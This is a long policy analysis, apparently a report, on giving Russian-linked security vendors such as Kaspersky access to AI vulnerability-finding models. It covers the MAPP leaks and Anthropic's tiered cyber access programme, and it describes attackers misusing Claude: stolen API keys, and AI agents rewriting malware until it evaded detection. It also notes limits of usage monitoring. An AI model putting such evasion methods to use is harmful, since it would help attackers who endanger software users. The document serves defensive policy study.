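According to *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the DHS order required agencies to stop buying Acronis products at once, request any exceptions within 60 days and remove existing products within 180 days. DHS didn't publish the order until 30 October, after the time for requesting exceptions had passed and less than three months before the removal deadline of 27 January 2027. Agencies had presumably known since the summer, but contractors running systems for them may not have learned of the order until the autumn.

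DHS gave a public reason this time, which was that Acronis's tools have privileged or "root" access to customers' systems and so can see and control a great deal. The same is true of most backup software, because a program can't restore a whole computer without being able to read and replace nearly everything on it. That access would make any dishonest backup company dangerous, but it doesn't explain why the government distrusts Acronis in particular.

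The likely reason is Acronis's possible ties to Russia, which American officials had been examining for almost ten years, according to sources who spoke to Nextgov. *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a review that continued under several administrations. The Moscow Times reports that, according to a former DHS employee, investigators had looked at whether Russian staff were still helping to develop the products. This was sensible to check, because although the FSB has little hold over a Swiss company with a Swedish owner, it can put pressure on a programmer who lives in Russia or whose parents do. The exclusion would be easy to defend if investigators found such programmers, but the published reasons don't show whether they did. If they found none, the government was still holding the company's origins against it.

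Acronis SCS, which made backup software for the American public sector, once had a product approved for use on Defense Department networks. In a press release carried by Defense Daily, *Acronis SCS Hardened Backup Software Earns DoDIN APL Certification*, Tom Ridge, the first head of DHS, praised the product as suitable for the government's "most sensitive environments". The 2026 DHS order nevertheless names Acronis SCS specifically. The order does not contradict the approval. Testers assess a product as they find it, so their approval could not settle DHS's concern about who might control the supplier later. But the change will discourage other companies with Russian roots from spending money on special versions for the government.

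The Acronis orders are narrower than the 2024 ban on Kaspersky sales. They resemble the 2017 measures against Kaspersky, applying to federal purchases and to systems that agencies or their contractors run, so American businesses can still buy Acronis software. Leaving Russia may therefore have helped Acronis with private customers, even though it did not restore the government's trust.

### Hidden owners and a Chinese AI developer

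In a criminal case from September 2026, American prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Oxygen Forensics and a Russian national of concealing that the company had Russian owners and developed its software in Russia, while it sold digital forensics tools to federal agencies. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russian-linked software sold to US government as CEO allegedly hid Russian control* that police have arrested two people. Prosecutors will have to prove the charges in court with documents and witnesses. If they succeed, they will have shown that the defendants deceived their customers, but not that Russian intelligence used the software. Kaspersky, by contrast, has never hidden that it is based in Moscow. A company that conceals its owners deserves more suspicion than one that discloses them, because its customers never had a chance to weigh the risk.

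DHS has also used the 2018 supply-chain law against an AI developer. On 24 July 2026, a week before the date on the Acronis order, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order removing the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that DHS cited the transfer of data to servers in China, possible malware and the overall risk to federal systems. The data transfer is better evidence than anything DHS published about Acronis, because anyone can check where the data goes by monitoring the app's network traffic.

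Besides the app, the order covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026). DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and run on their own servers, and a copy on a server in Virginia doesn't have to send anything to China. For products built on such copies, the concern about data transfers largely disappears, and the case for removing them has to rest on what the developer might have hidden in the model. Both DHS and its critics would find that much harder to check than network traffic.

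## Early access to vulnerabilities: Microsoft's partner programme and the AI programmes of 2026

Since 2008 Microsoft has given security vendors details of software flaws shortly before the fixes become public, through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). It therefore has to decide which foreign vendors it can trust with that information. Russian and Chinese companies have been members, so MAPP is the nearest precedent for an AI developer that receives an application from a company like Kaspersky.

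### A head start of hours or days

A security update reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the changed code and work out how to attack computers that haven't installed the update. Van Horenbeeck explained in *Inside the MAPP program* (2012) that by 2008 antivirus vendors were racing attackers to do this analysis every month. Vendors usually had protection ready hours or days after the update, but early access through MAPP, Microsoft's partner programme, means they usually have it ready when the update comes out.

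Members receive a technical description of each flaw, instructions for recognising files or network traffic that exploit it, and sometimes a proof of concept, which is a harmless file or program that triggers the flaw. They use this material to write signatures, which they are not allowed to release before the update. The same material would save an attacker a lot of work, because it shows which values in which parts of a file trigger the flaw.

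Microsoft now sorts members into four tiers.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly update | Intended members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, without proof-of-concept code | Companies that must by law report vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data |
| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

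Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, write their own protections and declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to third parties. They may not make or sell attack tools. Members also report to Microsoft 10 and 30 days after each update on how they used the information. Microsoft could use these reports to spot a member that takes the details and protects nobody, but they would not help it spot one that writes good signatures and also passes the details to a spy agency.

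Kaspersky was a member in 2018 and 2019. *Microsoft Announces Top Contributing Partners in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP)* (Brown, 2019) lists it among eleven candidates for an award for reporting the most vulnerabilities in Microsoft products between July 2018 and June 2019. Microsoft therefore kept Kaspersky in the programme after the US government banned the company's software from federal computers. It is less clear when Kaspersky joined or whether it has left. *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that Microsoft removed two Chinese members, Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the United States imposed export controls on them. If Microsoft treated Kaspersky the same way, the company's membership ended by the summer of 2024, when the Commerce Department put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List.

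### One confirmed leak and two suspected ones

Microsoft has publicly confirmed one leak by a named member. In its *MAPP Update* (2012), the company announced that it had removed Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firm, for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and had tightened its own controls.

The second case concerned Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. In early 2021, hackers linked to China exploited flaws in Exchange before Microsoft released fixes on 2 March. The Wall Street Journal reported that some tools used in a second wave of attacks, thought to have begun on 28 February, resembled proof-of-concept code that Microsoft had sent to partners on 23 February. The resemblance is fairly good evidence of a leak, though a leak would explain only the second wave. Microsoft investigated two Chinese members of the programme, whose names have not become public. It never confirmed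 what it found, according to Zero Day's *Sanctioned Firm Accused of Helping Russian Intelligence*, which quotes the Journal's passage.

Ben Hawkes of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, alleged that MAPP had "consistently been leaking to attackers since inception", as quoted in The Stack's *Positive Technologies sanctions open a can of worms*. He wanted Microsoft to give 24 hours' notice of a fix, and only to trusted partners.

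The third case, in 2025, led Microsoft to change its rules. In May a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking competition in Berlin. Microsoft scheduled a fix for 8 July, but at least three Chinese groups began exploiting the flaw on 7 July and broke into hospitals, national laboratories and the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Those dates are two weeks, five days and one day before the planned fix, which suggests that Microsoft was notifying one tier of members at a time.

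The evidence for a leak is the timing and the number of groups that attacked at once, and it is not conclusive. Hackers could have found the flaw themselves, especially after learning that someone had broken into SharePoint in Berlin, or the details could have leaked from somewhere other than MAPP. Beijing denied involvement in the attacks, and Microsoft declined to discuss its investigation.

Microsoft had good reason to worry about its Chinese members in any case. The Wire China counted 19, about a sixth of the total. Twelve were also official "technical support units" for a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of the twelve were in the top tier, which requires them to give the database at least 20 vulnerabilities a year, including at least three critical ones. Another member, Qi An Xin, owned 13% of i-Soon, a hack-for-hire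 company. Microsoft's ban on offensive work evidently did not rule out such a stake.

There are good arguments for keeping these companies in the programme. Their customers use Microsoft products too, and would be less safe if their antivirus vendors learned of flaws later than everyone else. Some also contribute a lot. Four of the eleven candidates for the 2019 award were Chinese, so Microsoft might have lost some useful reports if it had removed them all. Adam Kozy, who runs a consultancy on Chinese hacking, thought their membership gave the United States a better view of China's abilities, but he saw little sign that anyone was checking which partners behaved responsibly.

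As a compromise, Microsoft stopped sending proof-of-concept code to several Chinese firms and limited early access for members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as a spokesman put it in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now get six hours' notice before a fix is released. If China's 48-hour reporting rule covers flaws that companies learn about from Microsoft, a member with two weeks' notice had to report a flaw long before the fix, while a member with six hours' notice can comply after the fix is out. Members can still leak on purpose, but hackers have very little time to use the information before the fix is released.

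As worded, this rule covers a Chinese vendor automatically but might not cover a Russian one until Russia passes its bill on mandatory reporting. The bill was still unfinished in June 2026, so a Russian vendor that had received no order from the FSB could truthfully tell Microsoft that it had no reporting duty.

### Positive Technologies

Positive Technologies, a Moscow company that tests networks and looks for software flaws, is the only Russian member publicly known to have lost its place in MAPP, and it lost it because of US sanctions. The Treasury Department sanctioned the company in April 2021, accusing it of supporting the FSB and of hosting large conventions that the FSB and Russian military intelligence used to recruit hackers. Microsoft then took it off the list of MAPP members, SecurityWeek reported. Nobody had suggested that the company misused what Microsoft sent it.

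The Treasury gave few details, but an Atlantic Council report published the month before had given more, describing a Russian security company under the code name ENFER. Zero Day reported that cybersecurity expert Ryan Naraine had spotted language in it that closely matched Positive Technologies' own published history. A source told the site that it would not be incorrect to treat the two companies as the same. According to the report, ENFER found flaws and turned them into exploits on direct orders from FSB officers. It also took apart malware found on Russian government networks and rebuilt it for state use. The report said the FSB's methods included threats against employees' families.

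Positive Technologies called the Treasury's accusations "groundless" and said there had been no evidence of anyone misusing its research. It also said it reported every flaw it found to the software's maker. The recruitment claim means little by itself, since American agencies recruit at hacker conferences too. The claims about exploits are much more serious, but they rest on unnamed sources and a report that doesn't name the company.

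If those claims are true, they weaken one of the better arguments for Kaspersky, which is its record of reporting flaws. Positive Technologies also had an excellent record. It published details of 46 flaws in 2018 and said that Google, Apple and Adobe had thanked it. Yet it allegedly used other flaws to build attack tools for spies. American officials have not publicly accused Kaspersky of anything as specific, but its disclosure record doesn't prove that it has done nothing similar.

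Cutting off a company that finds flaws also risks losing its reports. Positive Technologies had reported three critical flaws in VMware's products that same month, and The Stack could not establish whether American companies might break the sanctions merely by accepting such reports.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

MAPP members learn about flaws that Microsoft has already found. In 2026 AI developers began offering vetted defenders models that find new flaws, which is a more powerful capability.

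Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and provided it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations. Babu's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia among them. The model could find software flaws and devise ways to exploit them. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Restricted Mythos Access to Roughly 150–200 Organizations*, Anthropic reported that it had flagged roughly 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, an estimated 6,202 of them high or critical. The number of real flaws would be lower, but the count is still far larger than Kaspersky's total of some thirty zero-days by the end of 2023. Mythos 5 followed in June, and *Behold Mythos!* reported that it outscored rival models in cybersecurity.

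Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in June, bringing the total to around 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times reported that Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, so being foreign did not in itself rule an organisation out. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model.

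Since October, most applicants have gone through a broader scheme, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes. Its three tiers all include Mythos 5.2, the newest version, with looser safeguards at each level. Glasswing members move to the top tier.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Malware analysis, responding to break-ins, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
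| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | Up to 25 |

Anthropic checks a person's identity with photo identification and a company's with a registration number. Red Team applicants must also state that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network traffic. A security company must prove that it works in the field, for example with a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw.

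Approved members must let Anthropic retain data from their use of the models so that it can look for misuse, but some organisations with a prior exemption can use the models internally without Anthropic retaining their data. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members that use the models to serve customers without separate approval also risk removal.

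The retained data may be more useful than the initial vetting. When Microsoft suspects a leak, it can compare the date of an attack with the dates on which it told its partners about the flaw. Anthropic could similarly check whether a flaw used in an attack had appeared earlier in a member's work, but only for members whose data it keeps.

A leak from an AI programme could also stay useful to attackers for much longer. A MAPP leak loses much of its value once Microsoft releases the fix, and Microsoft can schedule that release. If a member of an AI programme finds a new flaw and doesn't report it, the software's maker may not know the flaw exists. The AI programmes have no equivalent of Microsoft's main remedy, which is to give partners shorter notice.

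### How Kaspersky would fare

Kaspersky would easily pass several of these checks. Its identity is not in doubt, and Apple and Google have both credited it with finding serious flaws. But those checks only test whether an applicant is real and competent, which hardly anyone disputes about Kaspersky.

Its location would cause far more trouble. In October 2026, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the reasons an organisation might not get access. They included its legal and regulatory environment, the risk that others could divert the model's abilities, and "the risk that access could be compelled". The last describes Kaspersky's position almost exactly, because the company's own legal expert agreed that it must assist the FSB if the agency lawfully asks. Anthropic's wording is broader than Microsoft's because it covers a government that can demand help as well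 as one that requires routine reports. It also doesn't require any finding of wrongdoing by the applicant.

Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. This would count less against Kaspersky, which has Russian government contracts but sells largely to businesses and households.

Kaspersky almost certainly cannot get into the top tier, since the US government takes part in every review and has accused the company of cooperating with Russian intelligence. Because of the Entity List, an American developer would also have to consider whether it needs an export licence to give Kaspersky access to its model. The Commerce Department's exemption for informational services would not settle that question, because it covers only what Kaspersky may sell to Americans.

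Kaspersky does not appear to have said publicly whether it wants access to Mythos or has applied for it. It has written about hackers using Claude as bait, in a campaign it uncovered in May 2026. A hacking group known as Silver Fox spread fake Claude applications that gave it long-term access to victims' computers.

OpenAI has a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, by a user who had enrolled in it, describes Anthropic's programme as similar. By June OpenAI had also released a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a large group of partners for testing, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*. Kaspersky's chances of admission are harder to judge at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI may weigh compelled access differently even though the application process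 is similar.

### Stolen keys and Russian users

Vetting an organisation does little good if someone else can use its account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a program use an AI model, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic now makes members of its cyber programme replace such keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys in the Defense tier. Either rule would have shortened the time the thieves could use that key, but these rules would not stop an employee who has a legitimate login and works for a spy agency.

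The same report describes a hacking group whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which is linked to the Russian state. The group used Claude to attack government, military and diplomatic targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer detected it. Russian spies are therefore already using American AI models without help from a security vendor.

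They used the ordinary Claude models, though. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found only one misuse case involving Mythos or Fable, its more restricted public counterpart. That case was an attempt at distillation, which means training another model on the outputs. This is mildly encouraging about the restrictions, but Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects, and a member that secretly kept a flaw for its government would look much like a member using the model legitimately.

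### Receiving a patch instead of the model

Anthropic also offers a more limited kind of access, in which users get only a specific result, such as a patch or a security alert. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. A user who receives only a list of suggested patches cannot ask the model for an exploit.

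In Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, a customer chooses a collection of its own code, and Mythos scans it and reports each flaw with a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. A human must approve every patch. Other companies can build similar products if the customer can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. By December Anthropic was accepting applications for such products in the Defense tier, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model.

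The reasoning is partly sound, because writing a reliable exploit is often hard and this arrangement withholds the model's help with it. But the results still reveal the flaw. MAPP exists because skilled people can work backwards from a patch to an attack, and an intelligence service has such people. Restricting customers to their own code is therefore very important. A company that learns of flaws in its own product can use them against its own customers but hardly anyone else. If it could also submit a copy of someone else's open-source program, it would get a list of that program's unfixed flaws.

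For a security vendor, it also matters who runs the model. Anthropic lets approved companies offer managed services, in which their staff use the model on a customer's systems and the customer sees only the finished report. This protects against a malicious customer, but if Kaspersky ran such a service, its analysts would direct the model and see every flaw it found, and the FSB could order them to hand over the findings. To reduce that risk, somebody outside Russia would have to run the model and send Kaspersky only finished signatures or patches. Babu reports that Glasswing partners may already share findings, tools and code with security teams at other companies, subject to the usual norms of responsible disclosure. A vendor without access to Mythos could therefore still receive some of its findings.

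## How much state ties should count when access to AI tools is decided

Most of the official case against Kaspersky concerns what its software could do on a customer's computer. When the Bureau of Industry and Security banned sales in 2024, it cited the risks of kernel-level access, stolen files and withheld updates. These risks matter much less if Kaspersky applies to an AI developer for access to a model, because an account with Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't put Kaspersky's software on any more computers.

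Two of the bureau's points do apply to AI vulnerability tools. Kaspersky would still have to obey Russian law, and it already learns of flaws that the public doesn't know about. An AI vulnerability tool could let it learn of many more.

### What changes when the vendor is the customer

Access to an AI vulnerability tool gives a vendor a new capability, which can endanger people who don't use its products. A compromised scanner mainly threatens those who installed it. But if Kaspersky used a model to find a flaw in a popular email server and the FSB learned of the flaw, the victims would be organisations that run the server. Most of them may never have bought anything from Kaspersky, and switching antivirus products wouldn't protect them. The argument that private buyers should be free to accept the risk was a reasonable objection to the 2024 product ban, but it has little force here.

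An AI developer can monitor Kaspersky's use of a hosted model much more closely than Kaspersky's customers can monitor its scanner, which encrypts its signatures and uploads. The model runs on servers Kaspersky doesn't control, so the developer can log requests, look for suspicious ones and close the account. But the log covers only requests and the model's answers. If an analyst in Moscow read about a flaw in one of those answers and described it to an FSB officer that evening, the log wouldn't show it.

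Closing the account also leaves the vendor with what it has already learned. A leaked flaw loses most of its value only when it is fixed, and fixes are slow. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. By then the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

A developer could limit the danger by requiring the vendor to report every finding to the software's maker, or by using the logs to report the findings itself. Russian politicians might object to that requirement. When the State Duma rejected a bill on ethical hacking in 2025, one worry was that researchers would have to report flaws in software from hostile countries to the companies that make it, according to Slashdot's *Russia Blocks Ethical Hacking Legislation Over Security Concerns*.

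### Excluding vendors by jurisdiction

Anthropic already excludes some companies because of the government they answer to. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company whose ownership subjects it to control from a region Anthropic doesn't serve, wherever the company operates. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

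Anthropic argued that laws in authoritarian countries can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that companies find this hard to resist even if their staff want to. This is a strong argument because it doesn't depend on accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In Kaspersky's case, both supporters and critics accept that Eugene Kaspersky lives in Russia. A developer can often apply a rule based on country using public records rather than intelligence sources, and can treat all applicants from a country alike. The rule also lets the developer restrict access before any harm happens, which matters because a leaked flaw can't be taken back.

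The announcement names China but not Russia. If Anthropic doesn't serve Russia, the policy would probably cover Kaspersky's foreign units too, even those that now belong to a company in Dubai. Their majority owner is a person, not a company, so the 50% test might not apply as worded, but the broader language about control would.

The best objection to such a rule is that it ignores how a vendor behaves. It treats a company that has reported more than thirty zero-days like one that sells exploits to spies, so no vendor in the country gains anything by behaving well. It also works only on companies that are open about their owners, and the Russian state hackers who used Claude in 2026 did not need to apply as a security vendor.

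A rule based on nationality is cruder still, and the US government briefly imposed one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied to everyone who wasn't American, even though Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

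Anthropic couldn't reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched both models off, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). American defenders lost the models along with everyone else. One customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign staff from the rule for Mythos. Four days later Anthropic announced that the department had relaxed the controls, and it restored Fable worldwide, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). A rule about companies under a particular government's control would have been far easier to apply than one based on users' nationality.

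### American vendors face legal orders too

Every vendor has a home government. If a legal duty to help that government's intelligence services is enough to deny a Russian company access, it is hard to see why an American, British or Israeli company with a similar duty should be given it.

Good evidence supports this objection. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into encrypted iCloud data. The public knows about the order only because the Washington Post revealed it. *When the Chips Were Down, Russian Cyber Security Picked a Side* (Uren, 2025) goes further and argues that all security companies are patriotic and will support their country under pressure.

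China has acted on much the same suspicion that Washington had about Kaspersky. In January 2026 its authorities told domestic companies to stop using security software from roughly a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to Dawn's *China asks firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). The targets included Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and officials warned that the software could send sensitive data abroad (Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns*, citing three people who spoke to Reuters). Bloomberg, which saw the directive, reported in an article carried by The Edge Singapore that companies had until the first half of 2026 to find the products and replace them with Chinese ones.

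The objection shows that Russia isn't alone in imposing a duty to help the state, but not that the risk is equal everywhere. CNA treats a private company selling firewalls to a government agency as ordinary, but singles out a state's potential to coerce companies or to run intelligence operations against dissidents and civilian infrastructure. A developer can reasonably ask whether a government could demand details of a flaw and what it would do with them.

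It can also ask whether a company could refuse. Apple fought the British order in court and withdrew the affected encryption feature from British users instead of quietly weakening it. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, although Uren noted that nobody outside really knew what had happened. Telegram fought the FSB in the Russian courts and lost. This comparison covers only two cases that became public, and it leaves out any companies that complied quietly with either government.

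An American developer also can't judge this neutrally, because it has to follow American export law and its own government is among those that collect zero-days. A Chinese developer that refused to serve CrowdStrike for fear of the NSA would be reasoning much like an American one that refused Kaspersky. The fairest response is to put American vendors under the same logging and reporting conditions. These would burden honest members little, and flaws held by Western agencies can do harm too, since the tools the Shadow Brokers put up for auction came from the NSA.

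### Requiring evidence of misconduct

Kaspersky has argued for the opposite rule, that nobody should exclude a vendor without evidence of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the proposed ban lacked a sufficient factual basis.

The best case for this rule is that conduct best distinguishes an honest vendor from a dishonest one in the same country. A vendor that knows its behaviour will count also has a reason to behave well. The rule would also protect companies from governments that use security as cover for trade policy, some of which a developer will end up enforcing if it follows every government's blacklist. Dawn reported that Beijing was keen to replace Western technology with domestic products when it issued its directive, so its stated worry about data may not have been its only motive.

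But a leaked flaw leaves very little trace, so evidence of misconduct would usually appear only after someone had used the flaw in an attack, and perhaps not even then. A clean record also can't rule out a future government order. Refusing access isn't a punishment, so a developer can turn down a vendor without proving that the vendor would misuse the tool, just as a bank can turn down a loan without proving that the applicant would default.

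A developer should not require evidence about a vendor's conduct before refusing access, but it should consider any such evidence, whether it helps or hurts the vendor's chances.

### Matching access to the task

A developer can offer levels of access between full and none. Anthropic now sets access based on the work an applicant does and what the applicant receives. At the most limited level, applicants get products that deliver only finished results.

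This works well for a security vendor because its tasks differ greatly in risk. If Kaspersky gave a model ordinary criminal malware and got back a description and a draft signature, its customers would benefit and the FSB would gain almost nothing, since it could analyse the same malware itself. Scanning Kaspersky's own products for flaws would also be fairly safe, since the FSB could reach the company's customers more easily by giving the company an order. Searching for flaws in Microsoft's or Apple's software is the dangerous task, because a single finding could open millions of computers that Kaspersky has no access to today.

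The main objection is that these tasks overlap. Malware sometimes uses a zero-day, as it did in Operation Triangulation, and a good analysis then explains a flaw that the software's maker hasn't fixed. Anthropic's lowest tier also lets members check whether a suspected vulnerability is real. Defenders do this routinely, but it would also help a spy agency sort through suspected flaws.

The limits also need enforcement. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's code, products and systems, apart from independent bug hunting, and they attest to many of the required security controls themselves. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days, which is long enough to check an identity document but not to investigate who could pressure a vendor's engineers. For a company like Kaspersky, most of the protection would have to come from technical limits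 on what the model will do and return.

### Serving defenders wherever their customers are

No major AI developer appears to offer these tools to defenders everywhere without limits. Anthropic's stated aims come closest. The company wants AI to make all software more secure, and in June 2026 it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

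That aim is an argument for helping Kaspersky. ODNI put its customers at more than 400 million, and they will face attackers who use AI whether or not their antivirus vendor has it. Many are in countries with few alternatives. Kaspersky has signed agreements with Smart Africa and joined the African Network of Cybersecurity Authorities, according to NDTV's *Asia To Africa*. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Information Security Industry Expands International Footprint* warns that countries unable to afford Western security products may turn to Russian ones. Refusing Kaspersky access would harm hospitals in those countries that use its products, though they have no part in any ties it has to the FSB.

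CNA, quoted by Uren, suggests that some other customers choose Kaspersky because they distrust American technology companies after the Snowden leaks. These customers may not switch to an American vendor even if it has a better AI model.

Isolation also doesn't seem to shrink these companies. Kaspersky, Positive Technologies and Security Code, which supplies the Russian government, all made record profits in 2024. Sherman (2025), in *Russia's Cyber Firms Are Getting Rich During War*, saw such profits as a challenge to American efforts to cut Russia off. If a vendor that is refused access to AI tools stays profitable and keeps its customers, much of the harm falls on those customers.

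A developer can help Kaspersky's customers without giving Kaspersky a model. When a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Windows and Microsoft fixes it, Kaspersky's customers get the same update as everyone else. They lose only what Kaspersky would have added with the model, such as quicker analysis of new malware and protection for machines that haven't installed the fix. That loss is real, especially where people update slowly, but it is much smaller than the customer count suggests. A large customer base also makes a leak more dangerous, because Kaspersky's telemetry records which customers run the flawed program.

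### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. They show how the considerations fit together and are not estimates for Kaspersky or any other company.

Suppose a developer believes that one in five security vendors in a certain country would pass their findings to the government. The odds that any one of them leaks are then 1 to 4. The developer learns that a foreign intelligence agency has published a hostile assessment of one particular vendor. The developer judges that the agency would be four times as likely to write this about a vendor that leaks as about one that doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 1. The vendor also has a good record of reporting flaws, which the developer thinks is half as common among vendors that leak. This halves the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of one third.

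If the benefit of access counts only when the vendor passes nothing on, full access has a two-thirds chance of producing the benefit and a one-third chance of producing the harm of a leak. Full access is worth granting only if that harm is less than twice the benefit.

Results-only access might provide half the benefit of full access and a tenth of the harm. The expected benefit would then be a third of the original benefit, and the expected harm a thirtieth of the original harm. With these numbers, results-only access is worth granting as long as a leak under full access would do less than ten times as much harm as full access would do good. Full access is the best choice only if the leak would do less than about 1.1 times as much harm as good.

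Real leaks could be much worse than that. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the software of most Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. A developer that thought a leak could lead to an attack on this scale might refuse even results-only access, unless the restrictions cut the harm by much more than a factor of ten. If they cut it by a factor of a hundred, because the vendor could scan only its own code, the limit on acceptable harm would rise to a hundred times the benefit. In this example, the design of the access matters more than the vendor's reputation, because further good news about the vendor that halved the odds would only double the limit.

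The duty to help the FSB belongs in the starting odds because it binds every company in Russia. It is a reason to start with worse odds for a Russian vendor than for, say, a Swiss one. It doesn't help a developer tell Kaspersky apart from other Russian vendors, since they all have the duty whether or not they leak. If the developer counted the duty again as evidence against a particular vendor and doubled the odds, they would rise from 1:2 to 1:1. The limit for full access would then fall from twice the benefit to the benefit itself, although the developer had learned nothing new.

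This mistake is easy to make with official documents. ODNI based its 2023 assessment partly on Russia's data laws, so only what the assessment added about Kaspersky itself should change the odds. The same applies to government restrictions on Kaspersky's products that were based mainly on Russian law.

A new law on state access to data should change the initial risk estimate for every vendor in the country. In December 2025 a State Duma committee approved a bill that would give the FSB free copies of databases held by organisations in Russia if it needed them for its work. Access would start in April 2026, according to Interfax's *FSB to gain access to copies of Russian organizations' databases* (2025). If the bill passed, a vendor that stored its AI findings in a Russian database would be a greater risk than before, however well it had behaved.

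### Evidence the developer can't check

The 4 for the hostile assessment is the least certain number in the example, because the developer can't see the intelligence behind it. The answer also depends heavily on that number.

| Weight given to the assessment | Probability of a leak | Full access pays if the harm is below | Results-only access pays if the harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds × 1 (ignored) | 11% | 8 times the benefit | 40 times the benefit |
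| Odds × 4 | 33% | 2 times the benefit | 10 times the benefit |
| Odds × 16 | 67% | Half the benefit | 2.5 times the benefit |

To choose a weight, the developer should ask what the agency would have published if the vendor were innocent. An agency worried about Russian law might write a critical page about any large Russian vendor, so such a page deserves a weight close to 1. An allegation with names, dates and an affected customer deserves more weight, because others could disprove it and embarrass the agency. The 2023 assessment makes a serious allegation but includes none of these details, so a modest weight seems right. American agencies may also have a motive to harm Kaspersky, because it exposed some of their best hacking tools.

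Anthropic has itself been subject to a government judgment that outsiders couldn't examine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that the Commerce Department didn't publish its June order, its reasons or its legal basis. Officials were reportedly worried about a way around the models' safety controls. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The department relaxed the export controls within three weeks. This is a reason not to treat an unexplained official decision as settled fact, though it doesn't prove that the officials were wrong, because they may have got changes they wanted.

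A developer, ideally through staff with security clearances, could ask the government a narrower question, such as whether Russian hackers have ever used a flaw that this vendor had found but not yet reported. The answer would be more useful than another general warning. Without an answer, the developer could decide on the public evidence alone and use results-only access to limit the damage if the secret evidence against the vendor turned out to be sound.

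Secret evidence could also influence the US government's reviews of applications for Anthropic's top tier without anyone at Anthropic seeing it. Relying on such evidence may be acceptable for tools that can attack power grids, but for ordinary malware analysis it would give the vendor applying too little chance to respond.

### When others have similar models

Refusing a vendor access matters less if it can get the same capability elsewhere. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release the models without safeguards against misuse. If one of these models had open weights, Kaspersky could download it and run it in Moscow, where no foreign developer could log its requests or close its account.

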